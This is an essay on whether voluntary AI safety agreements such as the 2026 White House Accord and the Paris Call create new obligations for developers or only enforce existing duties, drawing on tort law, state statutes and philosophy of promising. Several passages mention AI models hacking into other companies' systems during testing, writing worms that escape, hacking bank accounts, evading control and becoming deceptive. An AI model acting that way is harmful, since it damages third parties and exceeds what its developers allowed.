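# Whether voluntary agreements among AI developers create new obligations or only enforce existing duties

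## What AI developers have agreed to, and the question this raises

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models have signed several voluntary safety agreements. They have promised to test their models for dangerous abilities, to share what they learn about risks with governments and each other, and, in one agreement, to withhold any model whose risks they cannot reduce. A compact is an agreement of this kind among AI developers, with or without governments as parties. No law requires a developer to join one. It is harder to say whether joining creates new obligations, since much of what the compacts contain seems like what a careful company should do anyway.

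The latest American example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Donald Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Other guests at the White House that day, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

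Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026) reports that when the press asked Trump whether the agreement was binding in any way, he answered, "I think it's morally binding." The page contains no penalty for a company that ignores the agreement.

### The wording of the accord

The core of the accord is a set of four layers of "controls and audits" for companies that train and deploy frontier models, meaning the most capable models of their time. The Tribune quotes the layers at length. In substance they are:

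1. Internal controls, with which the company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended (their "alignment"). The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
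4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the internal staff and the outside auditors and sees to it that someone fixes the problems.

Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies committed to embed outside experts in their development process, with the power to blow the whistle. The pact's actual wording is weaker, and a company could satisfy it with an auditor who visits from time to time. Other terms are also vague. According to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, the governance specialist Luiza Jarovsky noted that the pact uses "alignment" and "robust internal controls" without defining them or including a way to measure them.

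How much the executives took on depends on the accord's verbs, which change from sentence to sentence. The accord opens with a belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The natural reading is that the signers are recognising a duty they think AI companies already have, rather than creating one. The sentence is in the present tense and covers every company, including those whose executives left without signing, and Pichai and Musk cannot take on duties for Amazon. The words "its own" also fit the position of Zuckerberg, who had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards and held that each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). The sentence does not make any company responsible for what its rivals do.

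According to the next sentence of the accord, as reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), this responsibility "starts with" every frontier developer having robust processes and controls. This wording presents the controls as part of being responsible rather than as a generous extra from the signers.

The agreement uses its weakest verb for the four layers, which the signers "believe each company should implement". Connor Martin, a former Treasury official whose team negotiated security agreements with private companies, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should", because nobody could show such a statement to be false. A company that never hires an auditor may still believe that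 companies should hire auditors, so it would perhaps be hypocritical but would not have broken its word.

Martin concluded, correctly, that the document does not compel the companies to do anything, but its closing lines go further than "should". There the signers allow that it may make sense to turn the four layers into law over time, and add that, whether or not the law requires it, "each of our companies are committed to doing this". Being "committed" does not always mean making a promise, since a firm can be "committed to excellence" without having promised anybody anything. But this statement appears above six signatures, in a document subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and "this" refers specifically to putting the controls and audits in place. Most readers would take it as an undertaking, and the executives could have chosen other words. The undertaking does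 not give a date by which the companies will have done this, or indicate whom they are promising.

The firmest promise in the accord, and the least demanding for the signers, is that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices". Martin singles it out as the one place where the signers wrote "will". It would be easy to check whether they kept it. It is also the clause that most clearly goes beyond what the companies already owed. A developer may have to make its products safe whether it signs or not, but it has no general duty to meet with its competitors, and competition law often gives it reason to avoid them.

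### Earlier compacts, the Paris Call and the pacing proposals

The accord is one of several texts on different subjects. Some are agreements, some are pledges by a single company, and some are proposals that nobody has yet accepted.

| Text | Date | Parties | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | Seven US companies at first | Testing, information sharing | Agreement, in the form of parallel pledges |
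| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | Testing, information sharing, stopping above a risk threshold | Agreement, in the form of parallel pledges |
| Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators | September 2026 | Anthropic; OpenAI said it would follow | Testing | Unilateral pledge |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | Six companies and the US president | Testing and audits, meetings on standards | Agreement |
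| Paris Call | November 2026 | Nine states and nine companies | Testing, information sharing, means of shutting models down | Agreement |
| Amodei's pacing plan | September and November 2026 | None yet | Testing, slowing development | Proposal |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | November 2026 | None yet | Stopping at agreed limits until safeguards are ready | Proposal |

The Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments on 21 July with seven companies taking part, as Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) reported. They are more detailed than the 2026 accord. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the companies commit to red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests are to cover biological, chemical and radiological risks, cyberattacks, a model's control of physical systems and its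 capacity to copy itself. In the heading on information sharing, the companies promise only to "work toward" it, but they do commit to set up or join a forum where they can develop shared standards. The remaining commitments include guarding unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated sound and images, and publishing reports on what each new model can and cannot do, but none of them mentions pausing.

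Where the 2023 commitments concern particular models, they cover only those more powerful than the best the company had already produced. A duty not to endanger people applies to existing models too, so this starting point looks like something the companies chose. The companies also intended the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. This end date reveals less about the kind of obligation they were taking on. It could mark either the end of an obligation that existed only because they had agreed to it or the point at which the law begins to enforce a duty they had all along.

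Sixteen companies initially agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They undertook to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. This is the closest any of the signed texts comes to a promise to stop. However, each company sets its own thresholds, so it has a large say in whether the promise ever applies.

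World leaders and company heads signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026. The French presidency (Élysée) posted the text that evening as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Government of the Netherlands published it the next day as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Reports of who signed differ. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* counted six countries and ten companies and noted that the text remained open to new endorsements. The Dutch list has nine states (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). The Dutch list is probably more current, since it adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United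 Kingdom to BetaKit's six countries, but late endorsements cannot explain why it has one company fewer. The United States, China, Google and Meta are missing from both. Of the six companies behind the White House accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Dutch list.

The verbs in the Paris Call vary as much as those in the accord. Developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They commit to have mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, even during training and internal use. These mechanisms would let them pause a model, but they do not promise to slow development. The signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing arrangements for sharing incident reports among companies and governments,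 and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. A different type of clause commits them to comply strictly with safety standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised, which is a promise to obey the law where those standards are already law.

So far, efforts to slow AI development as a whole have consisted of proposals and steps by single companies. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed three steps: frontier companies would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access; democratic governments and industry would together govern the pace of AI; and the United States would seek coordination with China. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally,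 and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would do the same. Amodei also ranked possible government agreements by difficulty. He considered a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be harder still. The hardest would be a substantial limit on the overall rate of development, "or even 'pause'".

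In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) argues for developing AI slowly enough to steer it and calls a halt infeasible and undesirable. He outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing. He describes what Anthropic has done toward them as voluntary and unilateral. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and that a developer pass each limit only after showing that its safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

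Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a joint standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. ETV Bharat, drawing on a report by The Information, described the body's main task as setting practical benchmarks for the safety commitments the three companies had already made publicly.

### What it means for a compact to bind

Much of the criticism of the White House accord was about penalties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* reported that safety advocates replied to Trump that "morally binding" is not the same as enforceable. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. The advocates are right that the two differ, but this also means that an agreement without penalties may still be morally binding.

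An agreement is morally binding on a party if that party does wrong by breaking it without a good enough reason. It is legally binding if a court or regulator would treat breaking it as a breach of a legal obligation. It is enforced if someone detects and penalizes breaches, whether that is the state, a partner under a contract, or the parties themselves. Any of these can occur without the others. If I promise to visit a friend in hospital, I do wrong by staying at home, though the promise isn't legally binding. A speed limit on a road without police is legally binding but not enforced. Members of a price cartel may punish each other for undercutting, even though courts refuse to uphold their deal and a member who leaves it wrongs nobody.

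The six companies may still have obligations under the accord even though it has no penalty. But a president cannot make an agreement morally binding just by calling it so. If it would be wrong for the signers to ignore the accord, the two obvious explanations are that signing it created a new obligation or that they already had a duty to do what it requires.

A prior duty is one that a developer owes whether or not it has signed anything. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal test. If the company was wrong to let that happen, the reason cannot be that Brockman signed an accord about keeping models from hacking, because he signed it at least two months later.

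The other is a promissory obligation, which a party has because it promised or agreed. The board committee in the accord's fourth layer is a plausible example. It seems unlikely that morality always required AI companies to have an independent committee of directors in exactly that form. If Google now ought to have such a committee and Amazon need not, that is presumably because Pichai signed the accord and Bezos did not.

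A promise is normally made to someone, the promisee, who can demand that it be kept or release the promiser from it. The accord has several possible promisees. The companies signed alongside one another, and Trump signed too. But the text begins with the future of the American people and the world, and gives the confidence of customers and the public as a reason for the audits. Most of those people are outsiders, meaning that the accord affects them but they are not parties to it. If the companies promised only one another, they could agree to release one another without any outsider having a say, but they could not do this if they promised the public.

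*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, as saying that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. Accepting responsibility can mean acknowledging a duty one already has or taking on a new one. A boy who admits that he broke a neighbour's window already owed the neighbour an apology, but a woman who agrees to look after a neighbour's dog for a week takes on a duty she did not have before. Sanger reports that the executives agree they have a moral responsibility to get this right, which sounds more like acknowledging an existing duty than taking on a new one.

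### Three possible answers

If signing a compact is like taking in the dog, it creates duties. The developer owes the promisee something new, which a competitor outside the compact does not owe. This answer best fits the promise to hold regular meetings. It fits less well with a clause like the one against hacking, where the signers promise to avoid something that was already wrong.

On the opposite view, a compact only enforces duties that developers already had. Auditors, board committees and incident reports make it harder to neglect safety unnoticed, and a public signature gives critics something to quote. These measures can change how a company behaves without changing its duties. "Every company is responsible" fits this view, and so does the commitment in Paris to comply with standards that national authorities have set. Someone who holds this view can agree that compacts are very useful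 and deny only that refusing to sign frees a developer to be careless.

On an intermediate view, a compact settles what existing duties require. Almost everybody accepts that a developer must build its models safely, but that duty alone doesn't establish how much testing is enough or who should check the results. A compact can specify the duty by giving it definite content, such as a threshold or a deadline, so the duty is old but its content is partly new. The accord's claim that responsibility "starts with" robust controls fits this view, as does the planned standards body. But the accord itself specifies rather little, if Jarovsky is right about its undefined terms. Another question is who may specify the duties. The Los Angeles Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to Amodei's plan, saying that "a small group of commercially aligned companies"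 should not write the rules for such a technology.

One agreement can do different things in different clauses, so the disagreement among the three answers is more about individual clauses than whole documents. This disagreement matters in practice. Suppose that next year the six companies jointly and openly decide to give up outside audits because the audits slow them down. If their duty to have auditors came only from a promise to one another, they have released one another from it and nobody has grounds for complaint. If the agreement only helped to enforce a prior duty, they owe the public as much care as before, but have made it harder for anyone to see whether they are taking it. If the agreement settled what that prior duty requires, they must still build their models safely, but now have to show that something else serves the same purpose as an outside auditor.

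## What developers owe before they sign anything

Two of the three answers assume that AI developers already have duties, which a compact could enforce or make more definite. The most basic is the duty not to endanger other people. Philosophers have studied it mostly through small-scale cases involving guns and toasters, and courts have applied a version of it for well over a century.

### Why it can be wrong to endanger someone

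Suppose a man loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at his sleeping neighbour's head and pulls the trigger. The gun does not go off, and the neighbour never finds out. Smith (2024) observes in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* that nobody has come to harm, yet the man seems to have violated his neighbour's rights. A passer-by could have used force to stop him, and no amount of fun would have justified what he did.

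An AI developer cannot defend a dangerous release just by pointing out that nothing went wrong. If there was a serious chance that a model would help someone make a biological weapon, the developer may have wronged the people it put at risk, even if nobody ever used the model that way.

It is harder to explain what the neighbour lost. The philosopher John Oberdiek thinks that a risk narrows people's options even when they don't notice it, as traps on a path would limit where they can walk. A reviewer for Jotwell (2013) objected that a risk may leave someone with as many choices as before and only make a bad result more likely. The neighbour's case supports the objection, since he had the same choices in the morning as the night before. But most people are more certain that the man acted wrongly than they are of any explanation.

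The duty cannot forbid every risk. Anyone who makes toast creates a tiny chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills a neighbour. Smith describes two cases that count against the obvious fix, which is to forbid only risks above some threshold. In the first, the man picks his revolver at random from 100,000, only one of which has a bullet in it. Each revolver has six chambers, so the chance of a shot is one in 600,000. A threshold of one in 500,000 would allow the game, even though it is still plainly wrong.

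The second case comes from the philosopher David McCarthy. Someone with toxic waste to get rid of can tip it into a pond, exposing one neighbour to a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, or into a river, exposing a million people to a one-in-a-million chance each. A threshold for individual risk set between those two figures would forbid the pond and allow the river. Yet if the risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent.

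A widely used AI model can be very dangerous even if it adds very little to any one person's risk of dying, because it adds to the risk of so many people. These risks are often not independent. An epidemic, for example, would harm a great many people at once. For a given risk per person, this makes it less likely that anyone is harmed but increases the number of victims if someone is, and the expected number of victims stays the same.

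McCarthy concludes that even the smallest risk infringes someone's rights, but that a strong enough reason can justify the infringement. For example, a person who suddenly falls ill may take a neighbour's medicine without asking if they would otherwise die. Smith doubts that this justifies the small risk that making toast poses to a neighbour, because wanting toast seems too weak a reason to override anybody's rights. Smith instead asks how normal the harm would be, and not only how probable. Roughly, a toaster that kills a neighbour must have gone wrong in some unusual way, whereas a revolver that fires on a loaded chamber has worked as revolvers do. Under this approach, a developer whose model gets out of a test could not easily excuse it as a freak accident, now that OpenAI's models have broken into Hugging Face's systems during one.

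It also matters how much a developer would have to give up to avoid a risk. A laboratory that keeps a dangerous virus for research creates a risk that it can't remove without giving up the research, but it has no excuse for leaving the freezer unlocked. Similarly, a developer may be entitled to take some risks for the sake of a valuable model, but not a serious risk that a week of testing would have removed.

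Consent can make an otherwise wrongful risk acceptable, as when a patient agrees to dangerous surgery. Someone who uses a chatbot after reading a clear warning has perhaps agreed to some of its risks. But an epidemic engineered with a chatbot's help would also harm people who have never used one and never agreed to the risk. A developer can't ask all of them for consent, so it has to justify the risk by keeping it very small or by showing that the same people get something worth the danger.

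### Reasonable care, warnings and rescue

The legal counterpart of this duty is in tort law, which lets injured people sue those who injured them. Everyone must take reasonable care not to injure others, and a person who fails to do so is negligent. California's civil code has included this rule since 1872, as Kruger (2021) explained for the state's Supreme Court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*.

A company owes a duty of care even if it has signed nothing. According to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, the duty "is not derived from contract", and a company owes it to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. They describe three cases in which a developer could plausibly be liable already. In one, researchers testing a model prompt it to write a computer worm, which escapes and damages millions of machines. In another, a user asks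 a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. In the third, a company releases a model without checking how people might misuse it, and a criminal uses it to build a worm. Liability is least certain in the third case, because some courts may decline to hold a developer responsible for what a criminal does.

How much care is reasonable depends partly on cost. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose, the American judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an injury without it (P) and the size of that injury (L). Under his formula, omitting the precaution is negligent if B < P × L. Suppose that a test costs $5 million and would remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of $20 billion in damage. The expected damage is $20 million, so a company that skips the test is negligent. The formula is less helpful when nobody knows P, which is often the case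 with a new AI model.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), finds that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers currently. It covers models that a company uses only internally and models stolen because the company guarded them badly. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, wants the law to treat frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, like blasting or storing explosives. Developers would then pay for the harm they cause even if they had been careful. This proposal is more about who pays than about what developers may do, since a company can be liable for damage from blasting and still be allowed to blast.

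The sleeping neighbour can't sue for negligence without an injury. Even people who are injured may struggle to prove that a particular model caused their injuries, and a company can't pay out more than it has. These limits restrict what victims can recover, but they don't make it acceptable to endanger people in ways that never lead to a lawsuit.

The legal duty mainly covers dangers a person has created. Someone who comes upon a stranger drowning generally has no legal duty to help. The most common reason given for this rule, according to Kruger, is that people should be free to choose whether to help strangers. Another is that it is hard to write a workable rule for cases where fifty people might all have failed to attempt a rescue.

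The law makes exceptions for some relationships, such as those between parent and child or employer and employee. In *Brown*, three athletes whose coach had abused them sued taekwondo's national governing body and the US Olympic Committee. The Court of Appeal decided that the governing body could have had a duty to protect them, because it registered the coach and could ban him. It found no such duty for the Olympic Committee, which could regulate the governing body but had no direct control over the coach. The Supreme Court approved the Court of Appeal's method but did not rule on how that court had applied it. An AI developer is somewhat like the governing body in relation to its customers, because it can close their accounts, but it has no comparable power over its rivals.

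A duty to warn can arise in two ways. A developer that releases a dangerous model has created the danger, so reasonable care includes telling people about it. A duty to warn people about somebody else's plans usually requires a special relationship. The best-known example is *Tarasoff*, a California case about a 1969 killing. The killer had told his therapist what he intended to do, and the court held that therapists may have to protect people their patients threaten.

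An article in Lawfare argues for extending this duty to AI platforms, which owe their users less confidentiality than therapists owe patients. Fortune (2026) describes the obstacles: the platforms have hundreds of millions of users, violent talk often names no victim, and a company liable for what it knows may decide to monitor less.

### What statutes already require

Legislatures have added more definite duties. They count as prior duties even if the law came after the signature.

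| Law | In force | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury; protect whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if they threaten imminent death or serious injury |
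| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Duties similar to California's, with annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | 2 August 2025 for new general-purpose models; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | For the most powerful models: test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, keep the models secure |

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties are for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model that helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits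 a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. Developers may not make materially false statements about such risks. Each violation can be fined up to $1 million, and large developers can also be fined for breaking their own published frameworks.

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much like California's law, it requires developers to report imminent dangers to an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

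These state laws mostly require transparency, and none generally bans releasing a dangerous model. The version of New York's law that the governor signed in December 2025 prohibited deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk, according to Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026), but the legislature replaced it before it took effect. The EU goes further by allowing the European Commission to require a company to withdraw or recall a model.

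The replacement text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not mean that developers in New York may now release models that pose unreasonable risks. It includes a finding that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". California's law has the same finding and expressly leaves developers' duties under other laws in place.

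### Supposing the signature away

One can test what a clause in a compact adds for a particular developer by supposing that the developer never signed, while its models, its knowledge of them, the law and other companies' conduct stay the same. Whatever the developer would still have to do is a prior duty. Signing may still add something in such cases. For example, a witness already has a duty not to lie, but may do a further wrong by lying under oath.

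Developers would owe most of the testing they promised even without the White House accord, because a company can't take reasonable care over a powerful new model's dangers if it hasn't looked for them. Most of the details, such as which auditor to use and what thresholds and deadlines to meet, bind a developer only if an agreement or a statute sets them. From 2028, Illinois law will require large developers to have yearly outside audits, so that part of the accord will add less than it does now.

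An agreement on testing can still be useful when it repeats a duty developers already have. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. A developer that has promised outsiders access to its models will find it harder to avoid learning about such risks.

Existing duties only partly cover information sharing. If a developer's poor security lets thieves steal a model that is good at cyberattacks, the developer has helped to create the danger and should warn the people most at risk. If the theft threatens lives, the 24-hour rules may also apply, but they require the developer to inform the authorities, not its competitors.

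Suppose instead that a developer discovers that a common training method makes models deceptive and that a rival uses it. The developer neither invented nor promoted the method. Legally, it is much like a person who comes upon a stranger drowning. Morally, the case for speaking up is stronger, and Kruger acknowledges that the rule against requiring rescue can have morally questionable results. A phone call that might prevent a disaster takes very little effort. Sharing months of safety research is a much greater sacrifice and may reveal trade secrets. It is hard to find a prior duty to give that research to a competitor, so an agreement to share it could add a lot to the developer's existing duties.

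A promise to pause can mean withholding one model or stopping development altogether. A developer has a duty to withhold an unacceptably dangerous model even without an agreement, just as a carmaker must stop selling a car if it discovers that the brakes fail. This duty extends to internal use if the model could cause harm from inside the company. People disagree about whether a developer must stop development when its rivals would continue.

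| What a compact might require | Does the developer owe it without signing? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Testing its models for serious dangers | Largely yes | Reasonable care requires looking for dangers |
| Using a particular auditor, threshold or deadline | Mostly no | Other methods may be careful enough, unless a statute settles the matter |
| Warning people whom its own models endanger | Yes, where a warning could help | The developer created the danger |
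| Helping rivals to make their models safer | No clear duty | There is generally no legal duty to rescue, and the moral duty depends on the cost |
| Withholding its own unacceptably dangerous model | Yes | Releasing or using it would endanger others |
| Stopping development while rivals go ahead | Disputed | People disagree about how dangerous the work is and whether stopping alone would help |

### Whether developers already have a duty to stop

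In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place (Common Dreams, 2026). Sanders compared the companies to drivers racing towards a cliff, who should brake rather than just ease off the accelerator. Casar said the country must ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

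A bill does not show that a duty already exists, since laws can create new ones. But if Sanders and Casar are right about the danger, developers ought to stop even without the bill. A company that builds an AI it cannot control puts everyone at risk, including people who never agreed to it, and the harm could be too large to repair.

Supporters of this view can add that more testing will not solve the problem. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine how dangerous a model will become. They were arguing against regulating models case by case, but the point also applies to a developer's own decisions. A company that can't tell whether its next model is safe will struggle to claim that it has taken reasonable care.

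Amodei rejects a halt because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". In a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) on his blog thezvi, Amodei also accepts that AI companies should be responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. His position therefore leaves room for a duty to stop without any agreement, though he denies that the conditions for it hold now.

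Amodei also believes Anthropic makes the industry safer, because other companies copy its safety practices to compete for staff and customers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful developer stops and 8 percent if it continues, and that its own models account for 3 of those 8 points. A supporter of a ban could accept these figures and still hold that no company may impose a 3 percent risk of catastrophe on people who have not agreed to it, even if the total risk would be higher without that company.

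This reply depends on figures that could easily be wrong and that the developer profits from believing. If they were right, the people downstream would be safer because the developer carried on, and on McCarthy's view that is the kind of reason that can justify imposing a risk. But Amodei himself writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", and if the acceleration raised the total risk to 12 percent, the developer should stop by the same reasoning. It seems fair to expect the company that creates the risk to provide the evidence. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei explains neither why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely nor why it would notice in time if it could not.

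A developer also has options other than carrying on as before or closing down. Amodei said on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. A company can therefore slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals, though a six-week delay is very different from an indefinite stop.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if it included everyone who matters. Amodei's worry about authoritarian states is mainly that they would continue while others stopped, so it would largely disappear if they stopped too. His other two reasons against a pause would remain. It would still delay the benefits of AI, and he would still believe that AI can be built safely.

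## How a promise can create a duty that was not there before

A developer that has signed nothing has no clear duty to give its safety research to a competitor. If Google and Anthropic signed an agreement to share such research, each would seem to owe the other something it did not owe before, although nothing would have changed except that two people had written their names. In *Of the Obligation of Promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume compared this way of creating a duty to transubstantiation, the Catholic doctrine that a priest's words turn bread into the body of Christ.

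Hume agreed that people ought to keep their promises, but he doubted that they could create a duty simply by willing one. Philosophers still disagree about what else could create it. Some say the duty comes from the social practice of promising, some from the expectations that a promise raises, and some from people's power to bind themselves. The answer affects which company pledges count as promises and who may complain when a company breaks one.

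### Promising as a social practice

Hume asked what goes on in a person's mind when she promises something. She can't just be deciding to do it, since people may change their decisions without wronging anyone. She need not want to do it, because people promise things they dread. And she can't be willing the action itself, which lies in the future. That leaves only the possibility that she wills the obligation into existence, which Hume thought was absurd. In his view, an action is a duty if neglecting it displeases us in a certain way, and nobody can change what displeases people by a single act of will.

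David Hume concluded that people invented promises because they needed them. His example is two farmers, one whose corn is ripe today and one whose corn will be ripe tomorrow. Both would gain by working together on each field in turn. But they aren't fond of each other, and whoever helps first can't count on the other's gratitude, so each works alone and both lose their harvests. Promising solves this problem because a person who promises accepts that nobody will trust him again if he fails. Self-interest is therefore the "first obligation" to keep a promise. People come to see breaking promises as morally wrong later, once they see how much everyone gains from the practice.

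Hume found support for this in the odd rules about which promises count. A man must keep his word even if he secretly meant to break it, but not if he was obviously joking. Someone who promises a surgeon a fee for saving his life has to pay it, but someone who promises money to a robber does not, although both acted from fear. Hume thought only the convenience of society could explain such differences. The rule about secret intentions also applies to compacts, so a company whose chief executive signed the White House accord while privately planning to ignore it is as bound by it as one whose chief executive was sincere.

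Self-interest is a weak reason for some AI companies to keep their word. A company that quietly drops a promised test loses trust only if someone finds out, and a company that expects to build an overwhelmingly powerful AI before its rivals may not care whether those rivals trust it afterwards. It would still be wrong for either company to break its promises. Hume can say that people would disapprove, but not that the company has harmed its own interests.

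The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes how the American philosopher John Rawls gave the practice of promising a more direct role. In Rawls's view, nobody can promise without the rules of promising, just as nobody can hit a home run without the rules of baseball. The main rule is that a person who says "I promise to do X" in the right circumstances must do X, unless she has an accepted excuse. She must follow this rule because of what Rawls calls the principle of fairness, which requires people to do their part in an institution if it is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits. AI companies accept these benefits whenever they raise money or sell subscriptions on the strength of their word, so a company that then breaks its word is free riding on other people's honesty.

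But this view misidentifies the main victims of a broken promise. If Google broke its promise to share research, Anthropic would have a complaint that a baker in Lyon would not, even though the baker also depends on people keeping promises. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon made this criticism in 1990. Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace later proposed a compromise in which the practice of promising explains why the promisee trusts the promiser, and the betrayal of that trust explains why the promisee in particular has a complaint.

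### Promising as raising expectations

Scanlon himself thinks that promises can bind without any social practice. He bases the duty on a more general one, not to manipulate people unfairly, and states it as "Principle F", the F standing for fidelity. If A is the promiser and B the promisee, A must do X when all of these conditions hold:

1. A has freely and deliberately led B to expect that A will do X unless B agrees otherwise.
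2. A knows that B wants to be sure of this.
3. A is trying to make B sure, and has good reason to think that this has worked.
4. B knows that A has these aims and beliefs.
5. A wants B to know this, and knows that B does.
6. B knows that A wants and knows this.

A need not do X if B consents or if there is some special justification. Conditions 4 to 6 ensure that A and B both understand the assurance and know that the other does too. A wrongs B by giving B an assurance and then letting B down, even if B loses no money. Principle F therefore correctly identifies B as the person wronged, and it fits the purpose of many AI compacts, which is to reassure worried people.

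B needs a reason to be reassured, and usually the reason is that A has promised and so has a duty to perform. Under Principle F, however, A has no such duty until B expects A to perform. Suppose a sceptical reader asks why she should expect Meta to hire outside auditors. "Because it promised" is no answer if Meta's promise binds only once she expects Meta to keep it. The early twentieth-century Oxford philosopher H. A. Prichard raised a version of this objection, according to the summary *H.A. Prichard on promising*. *Promising by Normative Assurance* (Passi 2023) keeps the idea of assurance, but the promisee is assured of how the moral situation stands rather than of what the promiser will do.

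Scanlon discusses another awkward case, a friend who has broken so many promises that nobody believes him anymore. When he promises again, nobody expects him to keep his word, but most people would say he ought to. If he had no such duty, a developer with a long record of broken safety pledges would owe less under its next pledge than an honest competitor that made the same pledge.

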